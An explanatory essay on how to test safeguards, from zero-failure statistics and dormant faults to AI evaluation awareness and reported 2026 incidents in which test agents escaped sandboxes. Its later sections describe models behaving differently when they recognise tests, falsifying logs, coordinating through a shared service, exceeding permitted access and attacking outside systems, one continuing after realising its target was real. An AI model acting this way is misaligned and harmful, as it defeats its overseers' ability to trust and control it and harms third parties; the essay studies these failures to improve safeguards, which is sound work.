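Suppose a safeguard fails 10 percent of the times it is needed. The chance that it passes 10 independent tests in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent, so 10 passes wouldn't be surprising. The chance that it passes 30 in a row is about 4 percent, so 30 passes are fairly good evidence that the failure rate is below 10 percent.

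In general, a safeguard with a failure rate of p passes n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit, called the 95 percent limit, is the failure rate at which this probability drops to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations without a single complication. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without cutting a bile duct could still have a true rate of 3 in 100. The rule works well for more than about 30 trials. For fewer, it is better to solve the original equation, as in the first two rows here:

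| Passes without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The first row applies to the blind shear ram on the Deepwater Horizon, which had cut 6⅝-inch pipe once. A ram that failed 95 percent of the time would still cut the pipe one time in twenty.

After 300 passes, the limit means that a safeguard with a failure rate of 1 percent or more would have had at most a 5 percent chance of passing every test. It doesn't mean that there is a 95 percent chance that the failure rate is below 1 percent. A team that wants to reduce the 5 percent chance to 1 percent has to use 4.6/n instead of 3/n. If one of the 300 tests fails, the 95 percent limit rises to about 1.6 percent. Engineers who then repair the safeguard can't drop the failure and keep the 299 passes, because those tests were run on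 the old version.

The calculation requires independent tests. Suppose a team writes 300 dangerous requests by rewording ten originals, then uses them to test an AI model's filter. If the filter treats all versions of a request alike, the team has in effect done ten tests, and the limit is 26 percent.

The tests also have to resemble real demands and include each kind as often as it occurs in use. In the boiler example at the beginning, the valve stuck once in 1,000 demands, but one demand in ten was a surge too fast for it. If engineers tested this valve 300 times with slow pressure rises, it would probably pass every time. They would then calculate an upper limit of 1 percent on its failure rate, although it fails to protect the boiler on 10 percent of real demands. Software has the same problem. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based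 Systems*, point out that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another, and that tests in one environment cannot predict reliability in another.

An opponent doesn't choose demands at random, so the limit is weak evidence of how well a safeguard will hold up against one. A filter may miss only 1 in 10,000 of the dangerous requests in a random sample, but an opponent who finds a request it misses can keep using it.

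### How easily a bad safeguard could pass

The 3/n limit measures how often a safeguard fails. Engineers may instead doubt whether the safeguard covers the failure at all. Suppose they think there is a 20 percent chance that it doesn't, and the safeguard then passes a test. To work out how much doubt should remain, they need to know how often a safeguard that doesn't cover the failure would still pass.

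Suppose that 80 of 100 safeguards are good and 20 are bad, and that the good ones always pass the test. If the test passes bad safeguards half the time, 10 of them pass, so 10 of the 90 safeguards that pass, or 11 percent, are bad. If it passes bad safeguards only one time in twenty, 1 of them passes, so 1 of the 81 that pass, or 1.2 percent, is bad.

As a formula, with m for the chance that the test passes a bad safeguard, the remaining doubt is

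0.2m / (0.2m + 0.8).

The ability of a test to expose a bad safeguard, 1 − m, is its power. The table gives the doubt that remains after a pass for three levels of initial doubt:

| Power of the test | Initial doubt 5% | Initial doubt 20% | Initial doubt 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 11% | 33% |
| 95% | 0.3% | 1.2% | 4.8% |

GS Yuasa's battery scans belong in the top row, because they couldn't show the defects that the company was looking for.

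Repeating a weak test helps only if a bad safeguard gets a new chance to fail each time. If each repetition has an independent 50 percent chance of exposing a bad safeguard, five passes reduce the probability that the safeguard is bad from 20 percent to less than 1 percent. But the test may catch only half of bad safeguards because the other half have flaws it can never reveal. For example, a valve that is too small for a surge passes every test with a slow pressure rise. In that case, the first pass reduces the probability to 11 percent, and it stays there even after 300 passes. Engineers would do better to design a different test for the flaws that the current one misses.

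Planted faults are a good way to estimate power. If an inspector finds 19 of 20 planted faults, the best estimate of the inspector's power is 95 percent. But 20 is a small sample, and an inspector with a power of only 78 percent would find at least 19 about one time in twenty. At that power, a pass would leave about 5 percent doubt rather than 1.2 percent. The estimate also applies only to faults like the planted ones.

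Good safeguards sometimes fail the test. Suppose a faulty gauge makes 10 percent of them fail. If the test has a power of 50 percent, 10 of the 20 bad safeguards fail, and so do 8 of the 80 good ones. Someone who blames the gauge for a failure would then be right 44 percent of the time. Checking the gauge beforehand takes little effort and keeps people from using it to explain away a failure.

### Failures too rare to find by testing

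The number of tests needed is inversely proportional to the claimed failure rate. Supporting a claim of 1 failure in 10,000 demands takes about 30,000 passes, and a claim of 1 in a billion takes about 3 billion. In 1993, two papers independently argued that testing alone can't establish the very low failure rates that regulators and engineers want from critical software.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must not exceed one in a billion. A system exactly at that limit runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails, so testers with one copy would wait more than a million years to see a failure. They would wait 114,000 years with ten copies, which is about as many as most budgets allow, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

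Extrapolating from early tests doesn't save enough time to make very high reliability practical to demonstrate. In this method, programmers test software, fix each bug they find and extend the trend in the failure rate to predict how reliable the program will become. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first bug was fixed to 0.0008 after the sixth. For software that handles ten inputs a second, the mission requirement is about 3 failures in 10¹⁵ inputs. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet that requirement, and the last bug would take 340,000 years to appear. For the other programs, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

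The waits are so long because the bugs that cause the most failures usually appear first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

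Littlewood and Strigini then ask what a run without failures should lead someone to expect. They assume that failures happen at a constant but unknown rate and that the observer considers every rate equally plausible beforehand. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of running for another t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After running for 1,000 hours without failing, the software has a 50 percent chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing, and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of running another million.

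Littlewood and Strigini admit that it is unrealistic to assume an observer knows nothing about the software before the test. They therefore work out how confident an observer would have to be beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that the software has a 50 percent chance of lasting a million more. In one of their examples, the observer must already have given it a 46 percent chance of lasting that long. The test adds only four percentage points, so almost all of the confidence has to come from something other than the test.

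Rarely used safeguards are easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that handles one input a day, and can be tested on each input in a tenth of a second, could meet their target after about 16 months of testing. They warn that few real-time systems work like this, and someone also has to check whether each answer is right, which may take longer than the test. An emergency shutdown program for a power station could come closer to this pattern than flight-control software, because it acts so rarely.

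### What to add to the tests

Littlewood and Strigini also consider other kinds of evidence, including a developer's good record. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in all of n earlier projects, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, which leaves a 1 in 12 chance that the next system isn't reliable enough. The calculation also assumes that the new project resembles the earlier ones, and the researchers knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two software projects are.

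Mathematical proofs and independently written programs also help, within the limits described earlier. Combining several kinds of evidence justifies more confidence than any one kind alone, but Littlewood and Strigini expect the gain to be modest compared with the confidence some systems require.

Littlewood and Strigini returned to the question in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). By then, computers were fast enough to simulate far more tests. But when a program passes 3 billion simulated tests, the most likely mistake may be in the simulator or in the software that checks the answers.

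The 2011 article also suggests a better use for evidence from proofs and careful development. Such evidence supports a claim that the program contains no relevant faults at all, rather than a claim that it fails at some low rate. Suppose that engineers can justify a 99 percent chance that a small program is perfect, and that testing shows it would otherwise fail on no more than 1 demand in 1,000. The chance that it fails on a given demand is then at most

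0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001,

or 1 in 100,000. Testing alone would have needed about 300,000 passes to support that figure. The hard part is justifying the 99 percent, and the article complains that hardly anyone records how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

Another option is to rely less on the software. Littlewood and Strigini report that guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry allowed engineers to assume a failure probability no lower than 1 in 10,000 per demand for safety-critical software. Designers who needed a lower probability had to add separate protection. Some people have since cited the 1993 paper as proof that nobody can demonstrate anything better than 1 in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini reject this, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can do.

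Engineers disagree about whether to state such probabilities. Leveson would exclude predicted probabilities because they have so often given people false reassurance. Littlewood and Strigini reply to critics of this kind that anyone who prefers one set of engineering practices to another is claiming that it makes accidents less likely, which is already a claim about probability. Their reply is convincing as long as people also report the uncomfortable results. For a new flight-control program, the calculation may show that nobody has good grounds for claiming a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours.

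### AI models that recognise tests

Unlike a relief valve, an AI model may behave differently when someone is testing it, because it can often tell a test from real use. This ability is called evaluation awareness. A model that misbehaves only when it does not recognise a test would pass every test it recognised. Those tests have zero power to detect this kind of misbehaviour, so 30,000 passes are no more evidence of its absence than one pass.

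This complicated a study by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes their attempt to stop models from taking covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. The researchers trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, to read a set of rules against such behaviour and reason about them before acting.

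Covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent in o4-mini. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, the evaluation used 26 kinds of test, which went well beyond the situations the models had seen in training. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably in a test, and the training made such remarks more explicit. A model took more covert actions when the researchers removed these remarks from its reasoning and fewer when they added them.

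A simple calculation shows how misleading the improvement could be. Suppose that a model takes covert actions 13 percent of the time when it doesn't recognise a test, and never when it does. If it recognises 97 percent of tests, researchers will measure

0.03 × 13% ≈ 0.4%.

A model could therefore go from 13 to 0.4 percent by learning to recognise tests, without behaving any better in use. This is an extreme case that would require almost perfect recognition, but the before and after rates alone can't rule it out. OpenAI acknowledged that evaluation awareness may have affected the results and that rare but serious failures remained.

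Models can also learn to recognise tests without any safety training. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) traces this habit in o3 to an earlier stage, when OpenAI was training it to solve harder problems. During that stage, the share of alignment tests in which o3 mentioned being tested for alignment rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although the training included no alignment tests.

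Counting these remarks isn't enough, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model has recorded values above a permitted threshold and can falsify its logs to avoid a penalty. Late in that stage, the model took the wrong action 95.2 percent of the time and reasoned about graders or oversight in 54.9 percent of cases. By the time OpenAI released the model, these figures had fallen to 0.7 and 2.7 percent. The researchers couldn't yet tell whether the model had become more honest or had stopped putting its reasoning about graders into words.

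Some researchers instead look inside the model for signs that it recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied six models using a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In every model, the probe could separate test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. This shows that the models represent some difference between the two, but not that they act on it.

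### Which way recognition changes the results

A model that knows it is in a test may behave better or worse than it otherwise would. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for measuring evaluation awareness, points out that a model may behave badly if it realises that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

In a November 2026 OpenAI study, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar cases from real programming work. Unexpectedly, all six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being evaluated in 57 to 83.7 percent of the test cases, but in only 4.6 to 23.5 percent of the real ones.

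The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than whether they noticed the test. They succeeded 61.3 percent of the time when they correctly guessed that it measured respect for warnings, but only 22.8 percent of the time when they thought it measured resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the material, perhaps because they took the warning for one of those instructions. The researchers caution that they could match test cases with real ones only approximately. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use. The test was therefore useful for ranking the models, even though it gave the wrong failure rates.

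A small experiment that month found a large effect in the expected direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave two of Anthropic's models a programming task designed to tempt them to cheat. Telling the model, in one added line, that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut cheating from 34 to 7 percent for Fable 5.2, but only from 57 to 53 percent for the previous version, Fable 5.1. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but the comparison is easy to repeat with other models and tasks.

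Other researchers have found little or no effect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and others in which adding or removing remarks about being tested hardly changed the answers of reasoning models with public weights. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and others that compared how often 25 models complied with requests when they thought their answers were being observed and when they didn't. The difference was more than 1 percent in only five of the models.

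These results don't necessarily contradict one another, since they involve different models and different kinds of behaviour. But they do show that a developer can't correct its own test results with a figure from someone else's study. Subtracting ten points because another company's models behaved ten points better in tests than outside them could make the estimate less accurate.

### Attempts to correct for recognition

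The most direct remedy is to make tests look more like real use. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method that takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has a new model continue them before release. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* reports that models suspected a test about as rarely in these simulations as in real use, and much more often in traditional tests. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half between models, the method predicted the new rate better than the previous model's rate did in 8 of 11 comparisons. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. OpenAI also warns that when another model imitates tool responses, small inconsistencies can reveal that the environment is artificial, and that newer models are better at noticing them.

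Researchers can also try to stop a model from recognising a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Hua and others, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. When they adjusted its internal activity during a test, it behaved as it did with real users. This method may work less well on a model that learned to recognise tests gradually, and outside testers need access to the model's internals to use it.

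Observing real use avoids the artificial setting, and the zero-failure limit still applies. If a monitor finds no unwanted deletions in 30,000 sessions with a file-handling agent, the 95 percent limit is 1 in 10,000 sessions, provided the monitor would have noticed each deletion and future sessions resemble past ones. This evidence comes only after people have taken the risk, so OpenAI also uses auditing agents, which keep changing a task to provoke misbehaviour. These have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records to replace lost ones. Because the agents search for bad cases, their results don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

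An evaluator should sometimes withhold a verdict. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic has acknowledged its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers can measure.

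A developer can check whether a behavioural test would catch a model that misbehaves only when it sees no sign of a test. To do this, the developer trains a copy of the model to behave that way and puts it through the same evaluation as the original. If the copy passes, the original's pass doesn't reduce the doubt about this kind of behaviour, and the developer needs a more realistic test.

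## Check again after every repair and change

A test result describes a safeguard as it was on the day of the test. The relief valve may rust shut a month later, a mechanic may fit a larger burner, or a developer may put a more capable AI model behind the same filter. Any of these changes can make the coverage claim false, even if the original test was good.

### Dormant faults and periodic tests

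A dormant fault goes unnoticed until someone needs the safeguard. A boiler with a stuck relief valve runs as usual until the pressure gets too high, whereas a stuck thermostat soon makes the water noticeably too hot or too cold. English, Yunusa-Kaltungo and Palcic (2025), in *Hidden Safety Systems Failures and their Contribution to Catastrophic Events*, call a dormant fault of this kind a hidden failure and associate it with standby and protective equipment.

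One of their cases began with electrical work at a gas terminal in Milpitas, California, on 9 September 2010. During the work, two redundant power supplies began to produce erratic voltages. Pressure sensors gave falsely low readings, so the controllers opened the valves fully and the pressure rose. A pipeline from the terminal burst in San Bruno, killing eight people. The operators hadn't known that the power supplies would malfunction. The NTSB attributed the accident mainly to a badly welded section of pipe from 1956 and to the company's failure to find it, so the malfunction helps explain only when the pipe burst.

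Engineers look for dormant faults by testing at regular intervals. Suppose that a valve develops such faults at a rate of r per year, and inspectors test it every T years and repair whatever they find. Just after a test, the valve works. After t years, the chance that it has failed is about rt, as long as that number is small. The chance therefore climbs steadily from zero to rT just before the next test, and its average is

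rT/2.

This is the valve's average unavailability, the share of the time it wouldn't work. If demands come at random times, it is also the probability of failure on demand. With r = 0.02 and a test every year, it is 0.02 × 1/2 = 0.01.

The formula assumes that each test finds every fault. Suppose the yearly test finds only 80 percent of them, and the rest stay in the valve for its whole life of 20 years. The average is then

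0.8 × 0.02 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 0.02 × 20/2 = 0.008 + 0.04 = 0.048,

nearly five times as high. Most of it comes from the faults that the test misses, so testing more often barely helps:

| Test plan over 20 years | Faults the regular test finds | Faults it misses | Average unavailability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly test that finds everything | 0.010 | 0 | 0.010 |
| Yearly test that finds 80% | 0.008 | 0.040 | 0.048 |
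| Monthly test that finds 80% | 0.001 | 0.040 | 0.041 |
| Yearly test that finds 80%, plus a complete test every five years | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.018 |

The weekly tests on the Deepwater Horizon had this weakness, because they bypassed the miswired valve.

A test can also disable the safeguard. Suppose an inspector forgets to put the valve back into service after one in every 100 tests, and nobody notices until the next test. This adds 0.01 to the average unavailability however often the inspector tests, because each test is another chance to make the mistake. With monthly tests, this mistake would add about twelve times as much unavailability as all the faults in the formula combined.

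### The switch at Buncefield

Early on 11 December 2005, petrol was flowing into a storage tank at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London. The tank's level gauge had stuck, so the control room staff didn't see the tank filling. A separate switch should have stopped the flow when the petrol got too high, but it didn't work. About 250,000 litres overflowed, and the vapour exploded at 6:01 a.m. The explosion injured more than 40 people, and the fire burned for days. Nobody died, partly because it was a Sunday morning and the surrounding offices were almost empty.

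According to the British regulators' 2011 report on the causes, the switch had a lever for testing it. After a test, a padlock had to hold the lever in its working position. The people who installed and used the switch thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, and they left it off. The lever then rested in a position that stopped the switch from responding to a full tank.

The staff could have discovered this by repeating the test after putting everything back. If the lever was in the wrong position, the second test would have failed. Checking that the switch worked during the first test couldn't show what state they left it in afterwards.

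The gauge had also stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it themselves and sometimes called in a contractor, but nobody found out why it kept sticking. Each repair looked successful because the reading was correct again afterward. Because the gauge was unreliable, by December the site was depending heavily on a switch that couldn't work.

### When a repair closes only one route

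People usually repair the failure they have seen. This helps when failures happen at random. If ten causes each account for a tenth of a boiler's risk, removing one reduces the risk by 10 percent. But if an attacker or an AI system is searching for a way to reach a result, closing one of ten routes may not reduce the risk at all, because the other nine are still open.

AI researchers call this problem the nearest unblocked strategy. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains it with an imaginary AI system whose goal is to make people happy. When the system starts planning to give people heroin, its programmers add a penalty for that. It then considers cocaine, then a new drug that isn't on the programmers' list, and later an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. Each penalty blocks the plan the programmers had in mind, but the goal that made the plan attractive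 remains, and the next-best plan is often similar to the blocked one.

According to Arbital, this is likely to keep happening if the system searches for whatever meets its goal, nobody can list all the options, and the designers can't define exactly what they want. A programmer who forbids the centre square in noughts and crosses can check the other eight squares and see that none is equivalent, but nobody can check every way of influencing people.

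In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat used a program called Eurisko to design fleets for a wargame tournament. One of its tactics was to swap damaged warships with the fuel ships at the rear, which the rules allowed but players hardly ever did. The organisers changed the rule, but Lenat wrote that the changes created more loopholes than they removed. One new loophole allowed a damaged ship to sink itself so that it wouldn't make the fleet less agile.

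Arbital recommends specifying what a system may do instead of adding to a list of what it may not. Suppose an agent has deleted a company's files to free up space, and its developer blocks the delete command. The agent may then overwrite old files with empty ones. If the developer instead lets the agent change files in only one working folder, the developer doesn't have to think of every command that could destroy a file. The developer still has to check that nothing the agent can do in that folder affects files elsewhere.

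The problem can arise whatever the design of the model, because people also repair networks, permissions and filters one weakness at a time. A reader commenting on the article objects that sensible designers wouldn't try to maximise a goal with a growing list of penalties, because this is obviously a bad design. That may be right about how people will build advanced AI.

Armstrong, who proposed making AI systems indifferent to shutdown, suggested that patches could teach a system a general lesson. In his example, a cleaning robot breaks a white vase. Its owner forbids breaking white vases, and the robot then breaks a blue one. After several such patches, a system that learns from examples might learn not to break vases at all. Ideally, it would also learn to avoid very different kinds of harm.

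This works best when the intended rule is the simplest one that fits the patches. "Don't break vases", for example, is simpler than a list of vase colours. But if a person rewards the robot by pressing a button, the simplest rule may be to get the button pressed by any means. Armstrong leaves open whether a system could learn enough from patches without learning to manipulate people. A developer can test whether the robot has learned the general rule by holding some cases back. After patches for white, blue and red vases, the developer could see what the robot does near a glass bowl.

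### OpenAI's sandbox and the July restart

In July 2026, OpenAI repaired a testing environment that its AI agents had compromised and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By 8 July, agents were on the internet again. OpenAI published a technical report in August with a timeline detailed enough to follow its decisions.

The tests used ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit security weaknesses. OpenAI wanted to measure what the models could do at their best, so it ran them without the safeguards it uses for customers, and the sandbox had to prevent harm without them. The sandbox was supposed to isolate each test run from OpenAI's other systems and the internet, while an internal service supplied the software packages that agents needed. This coverage claim assumes that agents can use the service only to get packages and that agents in separate sandboxes can't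 help one another.

Both assumptions were false by the end of May. Agents had begun leaving notes for one another in the package service, and some had reached the internet. The table shows what people at OpenAI noticed and did:

| Date in 2026 | What they noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The tests continued |
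| 27 June | An alert led responders to an ExploitGym test whose agents were misusing the package service | On-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
| 5–6 July | The service had crashed, and responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it | They rebuilt it, removed a shared credential, blocked the known weakness and restricted agents' requests |
| 7 July | The rebuilt service was running | They restarted the cybersecurity tests |
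| 19 July | An alert reported unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems | They began stopping the tests |

Agents got out of the sandbox again from 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. According to Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 took part in the attack.

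In June, the team kept a test running after responders had linked it to activity that the sandbox was supposed to prevent. The coverage claim was about what agents could reach, and it had already failed, so the team should have stopped the test unless it had a reason to continue. The responders may have seen the activity as part of the test, since the models were supposed to attack things.

The July repair closed the weakness that responders had found. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered, so they treated the problem as a compromised service, although it also involved agents working together. As with the microswitches on the Therac-25, the repair may have fixed one weakness without removing the hazard.

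On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. If someone had counted these as tests, the 95 percent upper limit on the service's failure rate would have been 63 percent, even assuming that agents never changed their approach.

Two other causes remained. The internal research model behind most of the attack had been trained while the message board and internet access were available, and rebuilding the service couldn't undo what the model had learned. OpenAI later found that attempts to probe forbidden infrastructure had become more common during one of the training runs behind that model, because they sometimes earned a reward.

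Many of the test's tasks may also have been impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 percent), but these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Removing them, or giving agents an acceptable way to give up, would have left the agents with less reason to look for workarounds.

Before the restart, OpenAI could have had the same model try to reach a harmless target outside the rebuilt sandbox, while people watched, ready to cut the connection. The agents took only about a day to get out, so a test of similar size might well have found a way too. The testers could also have planted a message from one agent to another to see whether anyone noticed. Passing both tests would not have proved the sandbox secure, but failing either would have been a clear reason not to restart.

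The alert on 19 July also shows a gap in the monitoring. It was triggered by agents' activity inside OpenAI's systems, which OpenAI says didn't contribute to the attack on Hugging Face. Without that activity, there would have been no alert, even though the agents had been reaching the internet for 11 days.

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Green (2026) judges the decisions more harshly. He writes that the team that saw the message board in May did nothing about it. He also calls the July repair a band-aid, because OpenAI rebuilt the service without fixing a weakness in its operating system that had been public for weeks.

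There is less outside evidence about the early decisions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, spent six days at OpenAI for METR, which evaluates AI models. Their investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, so readers depend largely on OpenAI for what staff knew in May. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI set the terms of the investigation. Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) criticizes OpenAI's own report for containing little reflection on the company's decision making and safety culture. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered a faster response and says it is reviewing its processes separately.

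### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed the access.

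These models could reach the internet without breaking out, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company had left the connection open. Their instructions said that they had no internet access, so they mistook real computers for parts of the exercise, at least at first. One model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, while another realised that its target was real but continued.

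Trying to open an ordinary web page from inside the environment would probably have revealed the open connection in seconds. The same test could have passed at OpenAI, where the sandbox blocked direct access. A team that copies a check from another company's incident may therefore miss its own problem.

### What the companies changed

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it began the review. It said it would monitor test records continuously, improve its tools for investigating them, and check outside testing companies more thoroughly.

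OpenAI removed the package service from the research environment where the tests ran. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines, which are simulated computers, with two separate layers of network controls. It is also extending the monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and testing. Staff are expected to pause any activity that sets off a serious alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Under this rule, the on-call staff would have needed evidence that the test was safe before they let it continue on 27 June.

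These changes need their own tests. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. But the company applied the monitor to an attack it had already studied, so the result, like a filter's score on old attacks, is weak evidence of how the monitor would handle a new one. Wijk told reporters that the AI models his team used to analyse the incident often accepted the agents' reasoning too readily. A monitor built from a similar model could have the same weakness.

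According to the technical report, one check also isn't enough, because gaps can result from human error or from several changes that seem unrelated. OpenAI plans to have AI agents attack its research environments continually to find such gaps. In September, it paused training of its latest internal model after an agent in training reached an outside chatbot, according to Green. The changes planned in August therefore hadn't closed every route, although some were still in progress.

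### Whether a better sandbox would have held

Some engineers think the main problem was poor construction. In SC Media's *Hugging Face 'attacker' revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox*, Amazon engineer Eric Brandwine says the incident is more about the infrastructure and controls around the models than about models "going rogue". He wants security boundaries outside the agent's reasoning, where the agent can't override them.

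The agents at OpenAI shared a credential, a known weakness remained after the repair, and staff kept a test running after an alert. Anthropic's environment had an open connection. Better engineering would have prevented some of these problems, even without progress in making models behave well.

Others doubt that isolation can be good enough. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. An OpenAI employee quoted in The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* says the company tries to patch each escape, but nobody can patch everything a creative AI might do. Schneier's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) quotes the conclusion from a test of a model specialised in cybersecurity, which was that an off-the-shelf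 virtual machine can't contain such an agent because the machine has too many features the agent could attack.

That test doesn't rule out a smaller, purpose-built sandbox. A computer with no network connection and very little software would be much harder to escape from. But agents often need software packages, data or other tools for their work, and each connection adds something that could fail. OpenAI's agents got out through a service that someone had added to let the agents do their tasks.

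Isolating each agent also doesn't stop agents from influencing one another. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), points out that agents in separate sandboxes had changed one another's behaviour through a shared service. He warns that personal agents could do the same through email or shared documents.

Even a perfect sandbox doesn't prevent an agent from misusing the access it is supposed to have. The Coalition for Secure AI describes an agent that had permission to use a gym's booking system and, without escaping from anything, cancelled a reservation it should not have cancelled. To prevent that, the developer has to limit which reservations the agent can change.

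The claim that a well-built sandbox would have held is hard to test if people judge whether a sandbox was well built only after seeing whether it failed. Brandwine's view becomes useful when an engineer specifies the sandbox in advance and lets capable agents attack it. Until a design has passed such tests, a developer should assume that an agent could escape, and should have a way to detect and stop it that works outside the sandbox.

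### Changes that call for a new check

Small changes add up. Suppose that a team makes 20 changes a week to a sandbox and its surroundings, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of opening a gap. Over a year, the chance of at least one gap is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁴⁰ ≈ 0.65.

The team can expect about one gap a year, so the formula for periodic tests applies with r ≈ 1. If the team checks every month and each check finds any gap, the sandbox has a gap about 4 percent of the time. With daily checks, the figure is 0.14 percent. But agents that work around the clock may find a gap soon after it opens, so even a brief gap can be enough for an agent to escape.

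A team can't repeat every slow or costly test after every change, but it can automatically run the quick, simple ones, such as trying to open a forbidden connection. It can use the coverage claim to decide which other tests to repeat. If a change affects something the claim assumes, the team repeats the tests that depend on that assumption.

A more capable model affects many of the assumptions behind a safeguard, even when nobody has changed the safeguard itself. The model may find weaknesses that the previous one missed, recognise more often that it is being tested, or write more convincing requests for approval. Developers also tend to give better models more access, so a mistake that was harmless before may cause serious damage. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that a year earlier, the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal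 service, but that such access is now routine.

These changes should trigger a new check:

- **A repair.** Repeat the test that exposed the failure, then look for other routes to the same harm.
- **A test or maintenance work.** Confirm that the safeguard is back in service, as nobody did at Buncefield.
- **A new part, software version or setting.** Check what else depends on it, including backups.
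- **A new use or environment.** Repeat the tests under the new conditions, especially for parts reused from an older design.
- **A higher workload.** Measure again how many bad cases reviewers catch.
- **New staff, suppliers or procedures.** Ask the people responsible to show how they would respond to the failure.
- **A new or altered safeguard.** Check whether it interferes with the others or shares a weakness with them.
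- **An alert, a near miss or a repeated fault.** Find out which assumption failed before restarting.
- **More access, more time or more agents.** Test what the agents can do together and how much damage they could cause.
- **Further training.** Check whether the model has learned to work around the safeguard or to recognise its tests.
- **A more capable model.** Have the new model, or people using it, try to defeat the safeguards before relying on results from the old one.

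## Write the case down and have others attack it

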